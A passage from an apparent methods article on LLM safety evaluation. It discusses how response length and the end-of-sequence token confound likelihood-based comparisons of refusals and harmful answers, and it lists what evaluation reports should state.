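$$M_i = a + b\,(T_{u,i} - T_{s,i}) + \varepsilon_i.$$

The slope $b$ estimates how much each extra token adds to the margin, and the intercept $a$ estimates the margin for responses of equal length.

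*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses the same idea to adjust win rates. It fits a model of a judge's preferences that includes the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes the difference in word count when estimating how other features of a response affect a judge's choice.

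These methods need data with enough variation in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the AlpacaEval correction requires some long and some short responses from every model, but doesn't check for them. In one of its own experiments, training made responses 1,883 characters longer on average, so the adjusted win rate may have been inaccurate.

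In safety pairs, every harmful answer could easily be at least 200 tokens longer than its refusal. The intercept would then describe pairs of equal length, which the data doesn't contain. With an average length difference of 288 tokens, an error of 0.05 nats per token in the slope changes the intercept by 14.4 nats, nearly the whole 16-nat difference between S and C. Even with a perfect slope, the 12-token stock refusal would give C an intercept of +0.7, because regression on length doesn't correct for predictable wording.

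Regression also assumes that length has no legitimate effect on safety. If longer harmful answers contain more usable detail, and a model avoids them for that reason, the slope will include part of the model's real safety behaviour. Setting the length term to zero would then discard that part.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting a feature's linear contribution from a score will, by construction, remove the score's linear dependence on that feature in the data used for the fit. A low correlation between length and the corrected score in those data therefore does not show that the correction worked. The researcher has to test the corrected score on other data, including new responses from the model.

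### What a report should state

A report should give the distribution of lengths for safe and unsafe responses, the length difference within each pair, and the tokenizer used to count tokens. It should also give the accuracy of a rule that always chooses the shorter response. Barrios and Barrios show the value of such a baseline on a benchmark of safe and unsafe photographs, where a rule based only on image size was right 82.3% of the time and only one of the seven commercial models they tested scored higher. On a subset of 88 pairs matched for size, the rule's accuracy fell to 50%, and the ranking of models changed.

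The report should also state whether the score includes the end-of-sequence token. Without it, the score of "I can't help with that." covers every response that begins with this sentence, including those that go on to explain or comply, rather than only responses that stop there. If a model continues past the sentence nine times out of ten, including the token lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats. Barrios and Barrios left the token out, which suits single labels. For full responses, reporting both versions can help. If the evaluator cut a long answer off at a token limit, adding an end token would penalize the answer for stopping at an unnatural place.

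Evaluators should report results under at least two normalizations, such as the sum and the mean, along with the score of the opening alone. If these results differ on which model is safer, evaluators should report the difference instead of choosing the most favourable result.

Finally, the evaluator should let the model answer a subset of the prompts and have a judge label the responses. The evaluator can use a random subset to estimate how well the scores predict behaviour, and a separate set of prompts on which the normalizations give conflicting results to see which one to trust. The report should give the sampling temperature, the judge and the number of responses. If none of 300 independent responses to randomly chosen prompts is harmful, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).
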